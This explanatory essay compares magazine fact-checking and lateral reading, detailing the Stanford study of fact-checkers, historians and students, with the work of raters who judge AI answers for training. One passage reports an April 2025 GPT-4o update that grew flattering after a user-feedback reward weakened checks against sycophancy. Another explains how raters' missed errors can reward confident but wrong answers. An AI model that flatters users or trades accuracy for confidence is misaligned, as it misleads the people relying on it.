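# Professional Fact-Checking and Lateral Reading as Models for Verifying AI Answers

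## What fact-checkers do and what raters of AI answers are asked to do

Fact-checkers find out whether statements presented as fact are true. Fact-checking seems to have become a separate job at American magazines in the 1920s. *Time* set up a checking system in 1923 and *The New Yorker* followed some years later, according to the *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020) from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT. Companies that build AI chatbots now pay people called raters to do a related task. Raters read an AI model's answers and judge how good they are, and the companies use these judgments to train or test the model.

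Judging a chatbot's answer includes noticing errors, which are common enough to matter. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of the answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. Professional fact-checkers have methods for catching such problems, and in a Stanford study they judged unfamiliar websites far better than historians and students did. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact now runs its own benchmark, or standard test, of chatbots and published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

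### Editorial and political fact-checking

"Fact-checking" refers to two kinds of work. In editorial fact-checking, a publication checks its own text before it appears. In political fact-checking, an organization such as PolitiFact, FactCheck.org or Snopes checks a statement that someone has already made in public and publishes an article about it. Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018), in *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, describe editorial checking as in-house quality control and political checking as the work of a watchdog. Editorial checking makes an article more accurate, but readers rarely learn that anyone checked it. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on June 1, 2026, slightly fewer than at the end of 2025. Some publications have stopped fact-checking this way, including the *Washington Post*, which dropped its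 Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

Editorial checking comes in two main forms. In the magazine model, a person who did not write or edit the text checks it line by line. In the newspaper model, the journalist is responsible for the facts, editors question claims that seem doubtful, and copy editors may check names, dates and figures. The magazine model catches more errors, but it takes time and money, so many publications keep it for long or legally risky pieces. When Borel and her team surveyed outlets that cover science, only 34 percent used designated fact-checkers.

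Like a magazine fact-checker, a rater did not write the text they are checking and has no attachment to it. But a magazine writer gives the checker a draft annotated with the source of each fact and can answer questions about it, while a chatbot's answer may come with a few links or none.

### Vertical and lateral reading

Fact-checkers spend much of their work on the web deciding whether to believe pages from publishers they have never heard of. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), the Stanford education researchers Wineburg and McGrew distinguish two ways of doing this. Vertical reading means judging a source by reading down its own pages and weighing its features, while lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it and searching for what others say about it.

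In an invented example, a search for insomnia remedies leads to an article recommending magnesium tablets on the website of the "Northfield Sleep Institute". The vertical reader scrolls through the article and finds a sober logo, a .org address, twenty references and no advertising. The "About" page describes an independent research body. All of this looks sound, so the vertical reader trusts the article. The lateral reader glances at the page for a few seconds, then searches for the institute's name in a new browser tab and finds a newspaper report that a manufacturer of magnesium tablets founded the institute and pays its staff.

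The vertical reader read more but learned less, because the people whose honesty was in doubt controlled everything on the page. Wineburg and McGrew use the term "weak heuristics" for rules of thumb that rely on easily faked features, such as a logo, a .org address or a list of references. *Teaching Lateral Reading*, a set of school lessons from the Digital Inquiry Group, the successor to the Stanford research group, has students compare the two approaches.

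Taking bearings means finding out who is behind a source before reading it closely, usually by lateral reading. Click restraint means scanning a page of search results before choosing which one to open. In the example, the top result for the institute's name would probably be the institute's own website, so a reader who clicked on it at once would return to the source they were trying to check.

Lateral reading is limited by data voids, which are search topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the results. Golebiewski and boyd introduced the idea in *Data Voids* (2018) and warned that people with political or commercial aims can exploit these gaps. If the Northfield institute had coined the phrase "night magnesium debt", a search for it would return mostly the institute's own articles and shops that sell tablets. Several pages would seem to agree, but all of them would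 trace back to one interested party. Searching for the institute itself would still work, as long as someone independent had written about it.

### What raters do and where their ratings go

Raters are people paid to judge AI answers, and their judgments are used to train or test a model. Google has thousands of "quality raters," and OpenAI has "AI trainers" who do much the same job, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), which draws on an investigation by the news site 404 Media.

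Raters' instructions differ a good deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares two projects from 2022. Anthropic researchers mostly let their workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, while DeepMind researchers asked theirs whether an answer had broken particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Other raters are explicitly asked to check facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people take one sentence at a time from a Gemini answer, research it online and label it. The main labels were accurate, inaccurate, unsupported and disputed.

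The best-known way to use ratings in training a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes how it works. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any new answer, in effect predicting how much raters would like it. They then use the scores to train the chatbot. In the final step for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses, and the company scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

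When a rater overlooks an error, training can reinforce it. For example, one answer to a question about a medicine may be correct but a little clumsy, while another reads well but gives the wrong maximum dose. A rater who does not look up the dose prefers the second answer, and the training data records it as better without marking the dose as a mistake. Missing the error therefore has the same effect on training as approving of it, and the update makes answers of that kind more likely.

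An isolated mistake among many ratings will hardly matter, but mistakes that follow a pattern matter much more because the reward model can learn the pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which training amplified the flaws of a learned reward. Hosking and colleagues, cited in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), observed that an answer's assertiveness can skew how many factual errors people see in it, which gives some reason to expect a pattern. If raters judge confident answers more leniently, training will tend to reward confidence whether or not the facts are right.

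Companies also use ratings to measure how good a model is, and an error that raters miss makes the model look more accurate than it is. Google says that its quality raters do only this kind of work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a spokesperson who told the *Guardian* that ratings help the company measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The word "directly" allows for indirect effects, since a company that gets a bad score will presumably change something.

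Both uses went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The judges were ordinary users rather than paid raters, and the fault was flattery rather than false statements. Still, people had approved of answers they should have marked down, and the model changed accordingly.

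### Truth, support and trustworthiness

A checkable claim is a statement in an answer that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "the bridge opened in 1931" but not "the bridge is lovely." When such a claim comes with a link, a rater can ask three questions about it and can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to all three.

Whether a claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether that page is trustworthy are three separate questions. A page supports a claim if it makes the same claim, and a rater can usually check this by opening the page and finding the passage. A supported claim can still be false, because its truth depends on the facts, whatever the page says. The page's trustworthiness depends on who publishes it, what they know and what they stand to gain, and lateral reading is the way to find out.

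In an invented example, an AI answer includes the sentence "In Westmark, you can register to vote until seven days before an election," with a link. The table shows how the three answers depend on the real deadline and on the linked page.

| Real deadline | Page behind the link | True? | Supported? | Trustworthy page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Election office's list of polling stations, with nothing on registration | Yes | No | Yes |
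| 7 days | Anonymous blog known for made-up stories, which gives 7 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 days, since a change this spring | Respected newspaper's voter guide from last year, which gives 7 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 days | Election office's current registration page, which gives 15 days | No | No | Yes |
| 15 days | Page from a group that spreads false voting information, which gives 7 days | No | Yes | No |

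A rater who only looks for the words "seven days" on the cited page will pass two false answers, the one citing the old voter guide and the one citing the misleading group. A rater who only asks whether the publisher is respectable will also pass the voter guide answer, along with an answer that the election office's own page contradicts. The guide was correct when the newspaper printed it, so only a search for the current rule would expose the error. Outdated answers were among the faults in the voting study that Nix reported, so this kind of error is not unusual.

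Magazine checkers ask similar questions. For each fact, the handbook from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT has them ask where the information came from, how anyone knows it is true, whether the source is a good one, and whether a better one exists. Research on AI training has also begun to distinguish between support and truth. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) contrasts the two in its title, and its instructions for finding factual errors tell the AI model acting as judge to use its own knowledge as well as the reference material.

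Rating tasks do not always separate claims that the evidence refutes from claims that nobody could confirm. In the DeepMind study, a claim counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, and the researchers counted both "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate when calculating scores. That is reasonable for producing a single accuracy figure, but less helpful for repairing a model, since the two kinds of claim probably need different repairs.

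### The conditions of the work

Raters have little time for any of this. One rater of Gemini's answers told the *Guardian* that her time for each task had been cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more; the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the report. Participants in the DeepMind study rated about 25 sentences an hour. At 20 words to a sentence, a 500-word answer has about 25 sentences, so checking them all at that speed would take about an hour. Some sentences contain nothing to check, but skipping them seems unlikely to cut the time to 15 minutes.

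The slower pace did not guarantee good results either. Jain and colleagues compared the ratings with reference labels from people Google had trained in fact-verification. Individual participants, recruited online and not chosen for any skill at checking, were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote among several of them reached 80.6 percent, and an AI model with a search tool reached 87.7 percent. The rated answers date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the figures may not apply to the errors current models make.

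Expertise and pay are further constraints. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported from internal guidance that Google had told its contractor GlobalLogic to stop letting reviewers skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Futurism reported that GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour. Fact-checkers in science journalism averaged between about $28 and $34 an hour in a 2018 survey by Borel and colleagues. 404 Media found that contractors who reviewed AI output for OpenAI-related projects lost their jobs or assignments after using AI tools despite a ban, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026).

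Outsiders can seldom tell how reliable the resulting ratings are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found most major RLHF papers did not report in their methods how often raters agreed with one another.

Professional fact-checkers developed their habits in newsrooms, where they could question the writer, telephone a source and leave a dispute to an editor. A rater of AI answers has only a browser and a few minutes, so it is unclear which of those habits still work.

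## The Stanford comparison of fact-checkers, historians and students

The idea of lateral reading comes from one small study. Wineburg and McGrew asked 45 historians, students and professional fact-checkers to evaluate live websites on a laptop, and recorded where they clicked and what they said as they worked. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions than the other two groups, usually in much less time.

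### Who took part and how the sessions ran

Ten of the participants were historians with doctorates who taught at colleges and universities in California or Washington state. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, most of them in New York or Washington, DC. The other 25 were first-year students at Stanford, who each received a $25 gift card. The historians' average age was 47 and the fact-checkers' was 34.

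Earlier studies had mostly watched ordinary users, and Wineburg and McGrew wanted to see what skilled people do. They expected all three groups to do well, since historians question documents' authors for a living and Stanford rejects about 95 percent of its applicants. Wineburg called the sample "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility of information online*. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, called the expectation absurd. It does look optimistic about the historians, because Wineburg and McGrew note that most historians still do their research in archives of printed documents.

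Each session had six tasks and took about 45 minutes. The working paper reports three of the tasks in detail and describes the results of the others as broadly consistent with them. Participants explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. They could search, open new tabs and leave the site, and the researchers reminded them at the start of every task to do whatever they would normally do. Every task had a time limit, with a warning one minute before the end.

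Wineburg and McGrew wrote a scoring rubric for each task after trying the tasks out on graduate students and professors. To test the rubrics, McGrew and a research assistant who had not helped write them both scored about a quarter of the data. They agreed 92 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90. The scoring was therefore consistent, although two scorers can agree and still reward the wrong thing.

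### The pediatricians' websites

Participants first had up to five minutes on each of two websites with articles about bullying in schools. One belongs to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other belongs to the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article advises schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups of students. It looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract, references and a doctor's name at the top.

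The rubric gave two points for a specific and correct description of a site, one point for a vague or undecided one and none for a wrong one. Calling the two organisations equally trustworthy counted as wrong. On the College's site, all ten checkers scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. On the Academy's site, the checkers averaged 2, the historians 1.2 and the students 0.4. Every checker thought the Academy's site was more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College's.

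The checkers left the College's article after an average of 32 seconds. Only eight of the historians left it, after an average of 88 seconds, and 16 of the students did, after an average of 100 seconds. One checker reached his judgment in less than two minutes. He spent eight seconds on the article before typing the College's name into Google. He opened its Wikipedia entry, read about the 2002 split and saw links to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports by two civil rights organisations. After a minute and twenty seconds he went back to the article and stopped at its advice that schools should not single out any group. He took this to be about gay students, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

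### The sponsor behind minimumwage.com

The second task used an article arguing that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and jobs would be harder to find. It appeared on minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute. The institute describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. But Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. Neither site mentions the firm, so even a careful reader of both could not find the connection there.

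Participants had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com. Anyone who had not reached the institute's website by then received a hint that someone else paid for minimumwage.com, and three more minutes to find out who. The rubric ran from 0, for judging minimumwage.com by its surface features, to 4, for tracing it to Berman and Company. Before any hint, the fact-checkers averaged 3.3, the historians 1.3 and the students 0.52.

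On average the checkers needed 51 seconds to find the institute, the historians 3 minutes 40 seconds and the students 5 minutes 18 seconds. The students' average understates how long they would have needed on their own, because four-fifths of them had not found the institute after five minutes, when a researcher told them to look for a sponsor. Six of the ten historians also needed this hint. All ten checkers eventually got as far as Berman, in 3 minutes 25 seconds on average, as did six historians and ten students.

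One checker spent six seconds on the article and a little over two minutes on the whole search. She opened the "About" page, followed the link to the institute, read its description of itself and said, "This is profoundly not helpful." She then searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a website about public relations and lobbying groups. The entry called the institute a front and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had gone to its address and seen no sign of an office. She followed the citation to a radio story and used the browser's find command to confirm the quotation without reading the rest.

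A rater of AI answers can sometimes find a source's sponsor in a couple of minutes, even when no amount of close reading would reveal it. But at the checkers' average speed, tracing about four such sponsors would take all of the 15 minutes that the rater of Gemini's answers had for each task, leaving no time to read the answer.

### Who paid for the Vergara lawsuit

The fact-checkers were the slowest group in the third task, which concerned *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit in which nine school students challenged the state's rules on job security for teachers. Participants read a short news report about the verdict, learned that the students' legal bill exceeded a million dollars, and had five minutes to find out who had paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded an organisation called Students Matter.

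The students found Welch's name in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, the historians in 2 minutes 1 second and the checkers in 2 minutes 8 seconds. The checkers still averaged 3.6 out of 4, against 2.4 for the historians and 2.3 for the students, because the score depended on the sources participants used. Participants who never named Welch scored 0, those who named him from questionable sources only scored 1 or 2, those who used a well-established source such as the *Los Angeles Times* scored 3, and those who also confirmed the name in a second source scored 4.

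A mathematics student found the name in 34 seconds on a website that the California Federation of Teachers had set up to oppose the lawsuit. He did not comment on who ran the site. A fact-checker took 50 seconds, nearly 20 of which she spent scanning the search results. She skipped the federation's website and three results from Welch's own organisation, found the name in Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

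Both answers were correct. The partisan website happened to be accurate on this point, and the student lost marks for a habit that would mislead him at other times. The Vergara scores therefore measure how well people sourced their answers more than whether the answers were true. Sourcing is reasonable to measure, but the result is a weaker finding than the one from minimumwage.com, where most of the students reached a mistaken conclusion or none at all.

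### What misled the historians and students

The references at the end of the College's article did much to mislead the historians. Seven of the ten historians commented on the list, and they generally took it as a sign of quality. One looked at the footnotes, called the sources perfectly credible and concluded, "I can trust this site." Six of the ten references were to academic journal articles. The others were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative legal group.

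Scholars have good reason to look at footnotes in academic journals, because editors and reviewers have usually looked at them first and an author who misuses a source risks embarrassment. But anyone can set up a website and list references that nobody else has checked, and even a real reference may not support the text. Wineburg and McGrew quote Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, who complained that the College had taken language from one of his books out of context.

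Students paid more attention to presentation. They liked the College's name, logo, font and bullet points, and the absence of advertisements. One thought the .org address might mean a government agency had subsidised the site. Nine of the 25 students never left the College's site. On minimumwage.com, some clicked on whatever caught their interest, and a future chemical engineer spent two minutes on an interactive map of wages and unemployment by state, longer than he had spent on the article.

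Wineburg and McGrew attribute these mistakes to what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. In the psychologists' classic example, people hear that Steve is shy and tidy and decide that he is probably a librarian rather than a farmer, without considering how many people do each job. The College's page resembled that of a mainstream medical society, and most participants placed it in that category. They did not ask how many other kinds of organisation could produce a similar page. Nearly all of them could, because a logo and a reference list cost so little.

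Rules of thumb can still be useful, and lateral reading is one of them. Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, has shown that simple rules can beat elaborate methods. In one case, three yes-or-no questions helped doctors decide which patients with chest pain belonged in coronary care, reducing both the number wrongly sent there and the number wrongly kept out.

### Why the checkers did better

The groups differed most clearly in what they did first. On the pediatricians' websites, the checkers always took bearings before reaching a judgment, the historians did so about a quarter of the time, and the students almost never did. Taking bearings could begin on the site itself. Two of the checkers said they first opened the "About" page. They used it to find out whom to look up, but did not rely on its description of the organisation.

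The checkers also already knew a lot about sources. They could place publications on the political spectrum, and they knew that nonprofit status doesn't guarantee impartiality. They understood that a page may rank high in search results only because somebody has worked to put it there, so they often read the snippets on the whole first page, and sometimes on the second and third, before they clicked on anything.

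Search skills mattered too. One historian tried to read laterally about minimumwage.com, looking the organisation up after about a minute. But she typed "minimum wage.com" with a space, left out quotation marks, and added no word such as "funding". Google returned a page of results from the organisation itself. She added "conservative?", got nothing better, and went back to reading vertically, assessing the quality of the research on the organisation's website.

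Wineburg and McGrew suspect that the job taught the checkers to be careful, since they could lose their jobs over an error. The chief fact-checker of a national publication told the researchers that she warns her staff against hubris above all. Historians and Stanford students are used to trusting their own reading, usually with good reason. The checkers' incentive to be careful is largely missing from rating work, where nobody may ever discover a wrong judgment.

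All of these advantages came together in the same ten people, and the study gives no way of telling how much each one contributed.

### Profession or method

Two of the historians worked much like the checkers, so comparing them with the other historians is a small test of whether the profession or the method made the difference. Both left the College's article in less than half a minute. One opened the site's list of resources, found a link to Focus on the Family, an evangelical organisation whose founder he could name, and guessed the College's agenda. The other searched for the College's name, read a headline about its reaction to the ruling on same-sex marriage and concluded that the site was heavily ideological. On minimumwage.com, the same two men left the opening page after an average of 26 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 5 seconds for the other eight historians.

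The two historians who read laterally had the same training as the other historians and read the same pages, but they did better. This is evidence that method matters, and evidence against the idea that the checkers won because they were younger. The poor performance of the students, who were younger still, also counts against that idea. However, two people are a very small sample, and nobody assigned them to read laterally. They may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, such as how closely they followed American politics. The first of them would have learned little from that link if he had not recognised the name. Only an experiment that teaches the method to some people and not to others can separate its effect from the traits of people who already use it.

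The historians' weakness may also be limited to certain kinds of task. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?* compared fact-checkers, historians and students researching a contentious historical question online, and identified successful approaches among both the historians and the checkers. In the Vergara task, by contrast, one historian spent nearly three minutes scrolling through a court document that never mentioned Welch. Historians learn to go to the primary source, which would have been a sensible start for a history of the case but was the wrong way to find out quickly who had paid.

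### How far to trust the numbers

Groups of ten are small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that two or three times as many participants might have produced different results. They also acknowledge that three sets of websites cannot represent the whole web and that people may not behave normally while a researcher watches. They defend the time limits by arguing that people usually spend only seconds or minutes on a website, but they concede that everyone would surely have done better with an hour for each task. The study measured quick judgments, so it provides little evidence about what a historian could establish in an afternoon.

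The choice of tasks probably also favoured the checkers. On minimumwage.com, the rubric awarded points for finding out who was behind the site, which is the purpose of lateral reading. The rubrics did not cover whether higher wages raise food prices. None of the three tasks included an obscure but trustworthy website. A reader who distrusted every unfamiliar organisation would therefore have scored well, and the study cannot show how often checkers wrongly dismiss a good source. Wineburg and McGrew wrote the rubrics and also ran the sessions with the historians and checkers themselves. They do not say whether the people who scored the answers knew which group each answer came from.

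The working paper also appears to contain a statistical error. Wineburg and McGrew compared the three groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all 45 scores and produces a number, H, that grows as the groups separate. With three groups, an H above about 6 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The paper gives the same H, 27.5, for the College's website and for the Vergara task. That value fits the website results but seems too high for the Vergara task, where historians and students scored almost the same and the only difference Wineburg and McGrew report between two groups is a modest one between checkers and students (p = .016).

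The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. H equals the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups, multiplied by 44, which is one less than the number of participants. The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores instead of their ranks, so its values are approximate.

| Conclusion scored | Checkers, mean (SD) | Historians, mean (SD) | Students, mean (SD) | H as printed | H, rough estimate |
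|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College's website (0–2) | 2 (0) | 0.7 (0.95) | 0.16 (0.37) | 27.5 | 30 |
| Academy's website (0–2) | 2 (0) | 1.2 (0.79) | 0.4 (0.58) | 25.2 | 26 |
| minimumwage.com (0–4) | 3.3 (0.82) | 1.3 (1.4) | 0.52 (1.16) | 21.4 | 22 |
| Vergara funding (0–4) | 3.6 (0.70) | 2.4 (1.3) | 2.3 (1.5) | 27.5 | 6 |

The estimate is close to the printed value in three rows but far from it in the fourth. Most likely, someone copied the figure from the first task into the third. If so, the Vergara result is much weaker than it appears, with roughly borderline significance, but the results for the other two tasks are unaffected.

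A shortened version of the paper appeared in the journal *Teachers College Record* in November 2019. The manuscript that Wineburg and McGrew deposited in 2018 as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* covers the same three groups, but its abstract emphasises the checkers' strategies and drops the claim that they needed "a fraction of the time". That is a fairer summary, given the Vergara results. It is safer to check any test statistic for that task in the journal article before citing it.

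### What other studies of professionals add

*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (Heuer and Glassman, 2024) is the nearest thing to an independent test. Heuer and Glassman asked 20 American journalists and 23 members of a German state parliament to think aloud while they rated live news websites. Each person saw three sites that outside analysts had rated unreliable, and could leave them to search elsewhere. Depending on the site, 14 to 17 of the 20 journalists rated it unreliable or very unreliable.

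Like the Stanford checkers, the journalists paid little attention to appearances. Only four mentioned advertisements, compared with 20 of the 23 politicians, and only six mentioned design. Eighteen journalists considered who the authors were, and several looked up authors or owners on Wikipedia, Google or Twitter. Heuer and Glassman conclude that their work supports lateral reading.

It does so only in part, because seventeen of the journalists also judged the sites by their content and only 11 considered reputation. Fifteen used the site's description of itself, mostly without questioning whether it was true, which the Stanford checkers had avoided. These journalists could read vertically because the sites' content showed that they were unreliable. One had sections called "Disloyal Military" and "Progressive Fascists". The College's article on bullying contained nothing so obvious. Reading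 the page may therefore be enough to reject a crude source, but it is a poor way to establish that a polished one is reliable. The journalists and politicians can be compared only loosely, since the two groups saw different websites in different languages. Most of the journalists were also reporters and editors, although at least one had worked as a fact-checker.

*User experiences of evidence-based online resources for health professionals* (2008) cites earlier research with a similar result. In that research, experts judged health and other information online mainly by the reputation of the source, while consumers gave a lot of weight to how a site looked.

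### The objection that checkers only collected opinions

In November 2017 the American College of Pediatricians disputed the verdict about its website in *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*, which argues that the study praised the wrong people. According to the College, the historians and students had read the article and considered its references, while the checkers had hurried off to see what others thought of the organisation, relying on Wikipedia and on campaigning groups such as the Southern Poverty Law Center. The College called them "opinion checkers" who had fallen for attacks made on the messenger because nobody could refute the message. The commentary also accuses Wineburg and McGrew of bias and quotes their descriptions of the College, including "virulently anti-gay".

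The commentary's main author, Den Trumbull, also wrote the article on bullying that the participants had evaluated. A lateral reader would want to know that, and it is a good reason to read his defence of the article carefully. But, as he argues, it does not show that he is wrong.

The sessions contradict part of the objection. The historians and students did not check the facts either. They noticed that there were references, some of them from journals, and trusted the rest. One historian relied on the journal *Pediatrics* while admitting to not really knowing it. The checkers found facts as well as opinions, including when and why the College was founded and that a reporter had failed to find an office at the Employment Policies Institute. The charge of bias is partly justified for the rubric, which treated the researchers' own view of the College as the correct answer. But it cannot explain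 the results for minimumwage.com, where the sponsor was a public relations firm and the three groups ranked in the same order.

The best reply is that readers can't realistically be experts in every subject they read about online. Wineburg made this point, without mentioning the College, in an interview with Hess (2021), *The Stanford Scholar Bent on Helping Digital Readers Spot Fake News*. He said that people who think they can judge any text by reading it closely would need doctorates in half a dozen fields, because they meet virology on the web one day and economics the next. Looking at who is behind a page tells them whether it is worth their time, and checkers go back to the page only if they find its source trustworthy. Participants were also asked how trustworthy each site was as a source of information about bullying, and the publisher's record is relevant evidence for that. The checker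 who returned to the College's article understood it better because they had left it first.

This defends lateral reading as a way of deciding what to rely on, but a source's reputation cannot settle whether a particular claim is true, and here the College has a point. Its article claims in effect that anti-bullying programmes work best when they single out no group. The commentary cites a 2016 article reporting that two of the most effective programmes promote kindness in general. Wineburg and McGrew answer with figures showing that students who identify as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender are often bullied. Both could be true, since figures on who gets bullied do not show which programmes reduce bullying. Finding that out would require comparing the programmes' results, but none of the 45 participants had time to do so, and the rubric did not require it.

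Professional fact-checking does include that further work. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* lists five steps described by Lucas Graves, an ethnographer who studied American fact-checking organisations: choosing a claim, contacting the person who made it, tracing where it came from, consulting experts and showing the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes his account as still canonical and treats gathering evidence and reaching a verdict as separate stages. The Stanford tasks tested one part of the job, how checkers size up a source.

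People who judge information by its source alone make predictable mistakes. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* reports an experiment in which participants saw two similarly worded posts about the same scientific article, one from the BBC and one from the *Daily Mail*. They judged the BBC's post correctly 90.7 percent of the time and the *Daily Mail*'s 77.3 percent. *User experiences of evidence-based online resources for health professionals* describes similar behavior among health professionals whom researchers watched using the Cochrane Library, a respected collection of medical evidence. Most seemed inclined to trust whatever they found there, although the library also held material that Cochrane had not approved.

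Judging the claim itself is harder, even for professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They could label each article true, misleading or false, or say that they could not tell. All three chose the same label for only 49.3 percent of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7 percent. Their more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed less about political articles than about others. Allen and colleagues also warn that ratings of whole publishers are too coarse to sort accurate articles from inaccurate ones, because the same outlet publishes both. All ten of the Stanford checkers agreed about the two pediatricians' organisations, but their question was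 easier.

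## Checking a finished text line by line

Magazine fact-checkers mostly check whether each statement in a colleague's article is true, and judging unfamiliar websites is a small part of the job. In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) describes doing this at *The Atlantic* for a short section of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's March 2015 article about the Islamic State's religious beliefs. A very short article takes her a few hours, while a complex one with legal risks can take weeks or months.

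### From annotated draft to agreed wording

The writer starts the check by marking each fact with its source, usually in footnotes, and handing over the material behind it. In *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one*, the journalist Cross says she supplies contact details for everyone she interviewed, recordings and transcripts, copies of her documents, and her working for any figure she calculated herself. If someone in her story wears a blue dress, she submits a photograph of the person wearing it. At least nine editors told Borel and colleagues that journalists vary greatly in how well they prepare this material.

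Rolzhausen reads the article several times and studies its subject. The author then takes her through the sources, either in footnotes or in conversation. She also asks what the author is most worried about, which she calls the most important question. The author knows which source was evasive and which passage has little evidence behind it, so the checker can use an honest answer to decide where to spend her time.

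She then prints the article with wide margins and underlines in red pencil every fact she has to check. She marks legally sensitive passages with red marker and circled stars, which mean she must check them three times. Underlining every fact first makes it harder to skip a statement just because it sounds right.

Difficulty decides the order of work as much as risk does. Borel, in *Fact-checking 101*, a tip sheet for journalists, advises checkers to contact people early and to work through the easier facts while they wait for replies. (Borel also led the 2018 survey of science journalism and wrote the fact-checking chapter in the MIT handbook, so these are not three independent accounts of the magazine model.)

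The checker then goes to the source of each fact. One of Wood's main sources was Musa Cerantonio, a young Australian known at the time for guiding foreigners to join the Islamic State. Wood had won his trust over hours of interviews. Rolzhausen had to win it much faster, and both she and Wood feared he would not want to talk to a Western woman. He was cordial and candid, and by questioning him she found two problems in the article's second paragraph.

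Wood's draft cited Cerantonio's friends for the view that the group's leaders had a duty to declare a caliphate, an Islamic state under a single ruler. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that he knew the person from chat rooms and that they were not friends. Wood realised at once who he meant. The new wording was more accurate and more informative, describing a Western convert within the group whom Cerantonio had called "something of a leader".

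The draft also stated that the leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliphate. Rolzhausen asked two other people Wood had quoted about this: Anjem Choudary, a British preacher who supported the group, and Cole Bunzel, a Princeton scholar of its ideology. Both found the wording too strong. Cerantonio had told Wood this, but he took a milder position when Rolzhausen asked him directly. The line needed softening, but Wood had reported his source correctly, so a checker who only compared the draft with Wood's interview notes would have passed it.

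Rolzhausen puts a tick through each fact she has confirmed. Checkers who work on screen can highlight the whole text and remove the highlighting fact by fact, so anything still highlighted is unchecked. For each disputed fact, the checker explains the problem to the author and suggests new wording. Rolzhausen gives authors the benefit of the doubt because they have known the subject for much longer than she has. When she cannot think of an easy fix, she has often not fully understood the problem and needs to investigate further.

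An editor may overrule the checker and restore the original words. Borel advises checkers to record who made that decision and to confirm that the agreed corrections are still there in later versions of the article.

### How checkers treat different kinds of fact

Names and numbers are the simplest things to check, but checking them takes patience. As an intern at the magazine *Shape*, Cross read people's names to them letter by letter and struck out each letter on the manuscript. Borel's list includes distances, unit conversions, captions, anything the checker thinks she already knows, and ages, which may have changed since the writer finished the article. If the writer calculated a figure, the checker can repeat the calculation.

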